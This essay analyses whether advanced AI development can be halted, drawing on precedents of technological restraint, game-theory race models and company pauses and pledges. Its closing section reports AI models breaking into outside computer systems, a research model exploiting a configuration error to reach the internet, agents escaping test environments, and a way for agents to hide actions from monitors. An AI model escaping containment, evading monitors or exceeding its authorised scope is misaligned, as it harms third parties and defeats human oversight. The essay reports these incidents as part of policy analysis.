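Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said on a Carnegie Council podcast that "AI is not weather". People build it, and in most cases a very small group of them decides what to build. This is right, but it doesn't show that stopping would be easy, because people's choices can create a situation that none of them can end alone, as in a traffic jam.

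More encouragingly, stopping advanced AI would require far fewer people to cooperate than, say, stopping the use of petrol. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Leach quotes a report that nearly every AI start-up relies on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing.

Leach also notes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that strict regulation would stall it. Both claims can be true if American rules would hold back American companies while foreign ones carried on. But then the witnesses have shown only that one country can't stop AI alone. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He may have been right, but he was partly predicting the choices of legislators like himself.

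People have often held back valuable technologies. Grace writes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her other examples include nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering. She argues that economic incentives are weaker than people tend to assume, though she doesn't claim that all this caution was wise.

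AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the results:

- Geoengineering might provide $1–10 trillion a year in benefits by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even most of the research.
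- Many countries have blocked nuclear power or made it very expensive, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have saved thousands of lives by speeding up approval, but nobody did so until several vaccines had already passed ordinary trials.

Korzekwa's main doubt about these cases is that it isn't clear who would have made money from the technologies. A country that cools the planet, for example, can't charge everyone else for it. He expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, since AI companies can charge their customers, and this makes AI harder to resist.

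The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many more examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He thinks we underestimate restraint because abandoned projects leave few traces. In a later comment, Maas said he had found about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. Some will probably turn out to be technologies that were simply too expensive or didn't work very well. (Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century, but poor batteries may explain that better than any kind of restraint.)

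### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new toxins. Researchers largely complied for about seven months. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules, though it still advised against the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then gradually relaxed them as fears faded. Some researchers broke the rules, including a group in San Francisco that used a piece of bacterial DNA before the institutes had certified it.

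Some leading AI researchers have raised the alarm about their own field, as gene-splicing researchers did in 1974. But gene splicing was not yet a profitable industry, and most of the scientists depended on public funders who could cut them off, whereas AI companies have their own money and customers. The Asilomar conference also ended a short pause that covered only part of the field, so it is a better precedent for safety rules than for a halt.

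It also did not restrain military work. The Soviet Union was starting to use the same techniques in a secret weapons programme, which was much harder to detect than research in a university laboratory.

### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning to produce a baby, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nearly 30 years after Dolly's birth was announced, nobody has verifiably cloned a person. Clonaid, a company linked to a UFO religion, claimed in 2002 to have done it but never produced evidence.

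Grace says human cloning and genetic modification would make countries more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them, even without an explicit agreement not to. Their restraint is impressive if she is right about the advantage, but the temptation to clone people seems weak. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep, they implanted 79 embryos to get two surviving animals. An army that wanted cloned soldiers would have to wait about 18 years for them to grow up, and few parents want a copy of themselves. AI, by contrast, can earn money within weeks of its release and is already useful to armies.

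Cloning is also fairly easy to hide, since a cloned baby looks like any other. Its absence is therefore probably due more to low demand and social disapproval than to fear of getting caught.

### Heritable gene editing

Editing an embryo's DNA makes changes that the resulting person's descendants can inherit. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create a baby from an edited embryo before the technique was safe and had broad public support. A 2020 survey by the philosopher Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited creating babies this way.

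The best-known breach came in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and nobody has confirmed another such birth since. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

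He Jiankui needed only a small team and some fertility patients to edit embryos, whereas training a leading AI model takes a huge data centre. The building is hard to hide, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Embryo editing also has little obvious military use, and parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, so the strategic and commercial pressures to pursue it are weaker than they are for AI.

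Breaching a ban on AI could also do far more harm. He Jiankui endangered three children and perhaps their descendants. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, as Korzekwa fears, a prohibition that fails once in a decade would not be good enough.

### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, took effect in 1975. Nearly every country has joined, but the convention has no inspectorate to check compliance.

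The Soviet Union helped found the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Iraq and South Africa also had secret programmes.

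Most countries appear to have kept to the ban on germ weapons, but many of them gave up little by doing so. Germs are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that releases them, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. Germ weapons also offer very little legal profit. AI has far greater military and commercial value, so governments would have a stronger reason to cheat on an AI ban. Both technologies can be developed in facilities that also have innocent uses. A germ weapons plant, for example, can resemble a vaccine factory.

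Of these four cases, the Soviet programme is the best evidence that a halt could fail even after governments agree to it. It is also a reason to want better verification than the convention has, and AI's need for large numbers of specialised chips might make verification easier.

AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible cases of restraint but has not investigated them. On the evidence so far, the four precedents show that people don't always build whatever they can, but none involved a technology with AI's combination of profit and military value. Maas reaches a similar conclusion from his larger collection of cases. He says restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, belonged to a single institution or disgusted the public, and that these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

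### When believing it makes it happen

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because scientists wrongly feared that Germany would build one first. The German army had scaled back its project in 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project in late 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

Fisher and Severini think the belief that someone will soon build advanced AI could be self-fulfilling, because it gives each company and state a reason to try to build it first. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that promises of an unavoidable future attract investors who are afraid of missing out. Their money pays for the chips and researchers that make the promises more credible.

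Both enthusiasts and critics of AI can encourage the belief that advanced AI is inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that an essay by Amodei does this by presenting advanced AI as a faster way to reach a future that humanity was already heading towards. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds fatalism both in Andreessen's faith in markets and in the warnings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The comparison is a little unfair to the institute, which predicts catastrophe only if governments fail to intervene.

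The belief that advanced AI is inevitable has the most influence on people who would stop if they thought others would. A company that wants the profits whatever its rivals do will build it anyway. Anthropic's "calculated bet", by contrast, assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless. If Anthropic stopped believing that, it would lose its main argument for building at the frontier.

A belief can be self-fulfilling and still be true, so its bad effects are not evidence against it. It would also be unreasonable to believe that a halt will work just because the belief might help. But the claim that advanced AI will probably arrive soon unless the main developers and governments agree to stop is better supported than the claim that it will arrive soon whatever anyone does. The first claim also gives a company that would prefer to stop a reason to seek an agreement.

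## Why restraint by one developer can fail in a race

A developer that would rather stop still has to decide what to do until there is an agreement to halt. If it slows down and its rivals don't, it may lose the race without making anyone safer. Game theorists study choices like this by giving each player a payoff for every combination of decisions.

### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two well-known games, and the other's payoffs mirror them.

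| This developer | The other developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 2 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a developer gains even more by racing when it is certain the other will hold back.

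The stag hunt's name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. In this game the best choice is to do whatever the other developer does. Let q be the probability that the other holds back. Holding back gives 4q on average, while racing gives 3q + 2(1 − q), which is q + 2. Holding back is better when

4q > q + 2

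which means that q must be above two-thirds. At 60%, holding back gives 2.4 and racing gives 2.6, so a developer that wants a joint pause and thinks its rival probably does too should still race. But here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, good evidence about the rival's intentions can be enough to change its mind.

### What decides which game it is

The risk of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs stay the same, except that any race, by one developer or both, has a probability d of ending in a disaster that gives each of them −5. A lone racer then gets 5(1 − d) − 5d on average, or 5 − 10d, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once d is above 20%.

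At 30%, a developer whose rival holds back gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If the rival races, holding back gives −1.5 and racing gives −0.8, because the danger exists either way and a racer might win something. Holding back is the better choice if the rival is at least 41% likely to hold back too.

The size of the prize matters too. If a lone racer could win only 4, perhaps because others would soon catch up, a disaster risk of about 11% would be enough to make mutual restraint better than racing alone.

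Both developers also have to believe in the danger. Suppose one thinks the risk is 30% and the other thinks it is 10%. The sceptic expects 4 from racing alone, so it races whatever its rival does. If the worried developer knows this, its best reply is to race as well.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model of two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses avoids this risk. The key variable is how bad losing control would be, measured against the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

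- If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues accept that competition currently dominates, but argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, polls and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence is fairly weak, since a government can fund a safety institute and still care more about winning the race.

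Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) compares states' strategies, taking into account what AI earns on the way to AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These views may be compatible. The prisoner's dilemma probably describes two companies competing over a slightly better chatbot, but not two governments that both think the next system might kill them.

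### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons not to run it. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If both assumptions are true, a race has three dangers:

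- **War.** China would see an American project that could disable its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the threat, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. In the last case the race would be close, and the United States might lose it.
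- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

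They also give an example in which the United States would still race. It thinks a superintelligence it builds has a 10% chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing is then the smaller risk. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the choice, so the agreement's inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to be useful.

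Their table of payoffs seems to contain a mistake. It gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that defects alone, which would make cooperation best whatever the other state did. If those two numbers are swapped, a state can expect 10q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) from defecting, where q is the probability that its rival cooperates. It should then cooperate if q is more than one-ninth. That threshold is far below the two-thirds in the earlier stag hunt because they value mutual restraint ten times as highly as a mutual race. These payoffs are only illustrative, so they aren't evidence that so little trust would be enough in practice.

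The argument also applies only to people who accept both assumptions, so it doesn't cover a company racing for customers or a government that expects AI to strengthen its economy gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for restraint.

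### Whether a lead is worth the risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead because a healthy lead could make AI safer. The leader could use part of its lead to take extra time for alignment work, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that the United States could make it accept American terms afterwards without intolerable losses. They add that it assumes the American government would choose to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The last objection seems the strongest, because a lead doesn't help safety unless the leader is willing to give up some of it.

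Others think losing would be too dangerous. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who points out that a superintelligence race has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, since the loser can't build its own system in retaliation once the winner has one. After public figures called for a prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced over $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

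These are serious objections to the United States stopping alone, but they don't show that it should refuse a mutual pause. Ash also claims that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. If that were true, it would show that the United States should refuse.

The case for racing also depends on how bad defeat would be. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States treats Chinese dominance as no better than losing control of a superintelligence. If the 20% were entirely the chance of Chinese dominance, and such dominance were less than half as bad as human extinction, holding back would be better even without an agreement. The physicist Arthur Compton made a similar judgement about the first atomic test, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

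It isn't clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They think American companies have helped promote the idea of a race. China's public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, but in a stag hunt, a false belief that China is racing could be enough to start a race.

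### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In it, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

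The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference. Each team's payoffs are

- 1 if it builds a successful AI
- 1 − e if another team does
- 0 if there is a disaster

where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If both take full precautions, they score 0.5 and 0.2, and the stronger team wins safely. If the weaker team cuts its safety level to 0.6, it scores 0.6 and wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster.

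In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If there are n teams and one of them cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s × e/μ = 1/n

so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more, and more precautions when capability matters more. The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2.

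| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

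More surprisingly, it can be dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities. When they all do, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 takes only 30% of full precautions, while a team with a lead of 1 takes all of them.

This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead can give a developer time for safety work. However, that time depends on the gap between the top two teams. If the United States speeds up and this makes China speed up too, the gap may not grow.

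Sharing the winner's gains could also reduce the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores this possibility with this model. A binding promise to share would work much like lower enmity, because losing would be less bad. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20% and raises the average team's payoff from 0.08 to 0.48.

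### What safety costs

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once. Other models divide the race into rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay for their precautions and progress more slowly than careless ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out about a careless developer and stops buying its products.

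Suppose two companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast. Against a careful rival, a careless company gets 60% of sales instead of 50%. If exposure would lose it all its sales, carelessness pays only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. If precautions also cost a tenth of the market's value, carelessness pays if that chance is below one in three. Journalists, whistleblowers and regulators can therefore make restraint less costly by making exposure more likely.

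In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this kind of race with pairs of participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. Unsafe choices increased a player's own risk of losing everything at the end.

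The state of the race explained participants' choices better than their attitudes to risk did. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were falling behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their first-round choices also predicted their later ones.

These findings came from exploratory analyses, and people playing a short game may not behave like the board of an AI company. The careless player also bore all of the risk, as in the 2019 model. That setup fits a faulty product that ruins its maker better than it fits a superintelligence that kills everyone, including the people who were careful.

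### When rivals can watch and respond

In more recent models, developers can react to each other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a race in which waiting gives states time to learn more about a risky technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily in the background. There is no danger until the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by developing only as fast as safety improves.

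Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two limits:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
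- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race, and the upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one-half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. These correspond to a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster in the time a firm at full speed would take to raise its profits about sevenfold if its rival stood still. The chances are very high because the firms care only about their profits, not about anyone who dies. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of full speed, the chances would fall to about 10% and 18%, because pacing would cost the firms much less.

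When both outcomes are stable, the success of a slowdown by the leader depends on what its rival does next. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms that start level with safety each earn 0.40 by pacing forever and 0.34 by racing forever. But a leader that slows down against a rival that never stops racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

### When one developer's restraint helps

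A leader with time to spare has the best chance of helping by slowing down alone. In one case in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader should pause even though its rival will race. Pausing reduces its chance of winning to 62%, but it also reduces the overall risk of disaster from 15% to about 6%.

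However, a state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so "pausing" here means developing slowly and carefully. A leader that stopped completely would eventually lose its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also gives up waiting if safety is too far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting.

A leader might also persuade its rival to hold back by signalling that it will do so itself. In the first stag hunt, a rival that thinks the leader is 50% likely to hold back expects a payoff of 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing. If the leader can raise that estimate to 80%, the expected payoffs become 3.2 and 2.8, and the rival should hold back too. A signal is credible if a developer that secretly planned to race would be unwilling to send it, so cancelling an expensive training run is better evidence than a press release. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even a perfectly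 credible signal would fail, because the rival does better by racing whatever the leader does.

Conditional pledges can work in a prisoner's dilemma if the game continues. Suppose a developer promises to hold back until its rival races, and then to race forever. A rival that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while one that holds back gets 3 each time. If p is the probability of another round, holding back is at least as good when

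3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

which is true if p is at least one-half. Such a pledge costs the developer much less than stopping unconditionally, because a cheating rival can exploit it for only one round. But if a single round of cheating could produce a superintelligence that wins everything, there is no later round in which to punish it, and Ash's objection applies.

The developer also has to notice when a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if firms see each other's progress only after a year and safety advances at half speed, a firm that cheats gains half a year of full-speed progress before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing breaks down if the delay in seeing a rival's progress is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

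This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous. But the teams in their model choose once and can't punish anyone, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Finally, restraint is more effective if the rival relies on copying the leader. Suppose a follower is six months behind and makes a year of progress each year by copying the leader's methods, but would make only four months of progress a year alone. If the leader stops for a year, the follower catches up in six months and then makes only two months of progress in the rest of the year. The best AI in the world therefore advances by two months of progress instead of twelve. A rival with a strong research programme of its own would slow down much less and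 would probably end the year in front.

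## What companies and governments have done about slowing down

During 2026, several AI companies stopped part of their work, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI. These events are a rough test of two claims that opponents of a halt often make: that one developer's restraint changes nothing, and that joint restraint can't begin.

### Two public appeals

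In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

No major laboratory announced a pause. Musk's new company, xAI, released its first model that November. By the end of the six months, nobody had released a model clearly better than GPT-4, but that was because rivals were still catching up.

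Governments paid more attention to AI's risks after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, though it's hard to say how much credit the letter deserves, since ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

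In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, backed by Nobel laureates and other public figures, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end once there was enough public and scientific support for going ahead, so the proposal was for a pause rather than a halt. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but the leading companies continued their work.

No developer stopped after either appeal, so neither is evidence of what happens when one does. The appeals are also weak evidence that a joint stop is impossible. In a stag hunt, a company that would like to stop needs to know that its rivals will stop too, and it can't learn that from an open letter.

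### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pausing training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Under the policy, Anthropic would also test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make bioweapons, and would not release a risky model until it had strong enough safeguards. Other leading companies then published similar policies.

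In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

As in the race models, restraint is easier for a developer with a lead. But if two companies are level and each has promised to stop only when well ahead, neither will stop, even if both think the danger is serious.

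Anthropic had changed its commitments before. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, and Obsolete reported that the company had not fully met the 2023 commitment. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had already replaced that commitment. Companies have good reasons to revise their policies as they learn more, but rivals have little reason to hold back because of a commitment that a company can change on its own.

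The February change is good evidence that Anthropic expects pausing alone to have serious downsides, but not of what such a pause would achieve.

### What the companies stopped

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The companies then stopped or postponed some of their work, much of it involving reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

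| Company | What it stopped or postponed | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet new security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, as it reported on 31 August |
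| Meta | The launch of a Muse model | Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in mid-September |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September |

The first pause began after OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model past that threshold can find unknown software flaws and develop ways to exploit them without human help (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Sam Altman said the company needed a little longer to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long". OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks later.

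These pauses were all partial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs while the largest was on hold, partly to collect evidence that it was safe to proceed. Anthropic described its pause in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company stopped only some kinds of work and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after the post.

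The September pause was broader. It began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training 11 days after stopping. It described the changes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October.

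Restraint by one developer therefore had some effect, because OpenAI used the time to make its own systems safer, though how much safer is uncertain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

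Help Net Security reports that the stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. OpenAI's acceptance of these delays is at least a counterexample to the idea that a company in a race will never accept a delay for safety.

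But stopping is easier after an accident than before one. A company whose models attack other people's computers has selfish reasons to fix them. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, which would make it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would stop because of a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, as it might have to with superintelligence.

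### What rivals released meanwhile

Other developers kept releasing models during OpenAI's pauses:

- On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download.
- On 12 August, Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6.
- On 21 August, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash.
- On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.
- On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access.

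This list isn't proof that restraint is pointless, even though OpenAI stopped and the others carried on, because companies usually plan a release months in advance. Opus 5.5 came out two days after OpenAI's September pause began, and OpenAI didn't announce that pause until about 25 September, so Anthropic can't have trained the model in response to it.

To find out how rivals respond to a pause, we would need to know whether hearing about it changed their plans. For example, a rival might bring forward a training run, or cancel a rushed release because it was under less pressure. Companies rarely publish such decisions, and an 11-day pause may be too short to affect them. A developer three months ahead would lose only about an eighth of its lead in 11 days, so its rivals would have little to gain by speeding up. A year-long pause would be a much better test.

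OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had similar accidents within a few weeks, so each had its own reason to be careful. It would be wrong to say that Anthropic and Meta slowed down because OpenAI did. Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

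### One company's pledge and its rival's reply

The accidents also led to calls for everyone to slow down together. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that more than 1,000 tech employees signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but he now proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

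*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei calling embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". The idea is that a company could safely slow down if people it trusted were watching its rivals. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Musk and Altman replied quickly. Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. That promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's decision changing what another said it would do, but it was about oversight, and letting evaluators in doesn't slow development.

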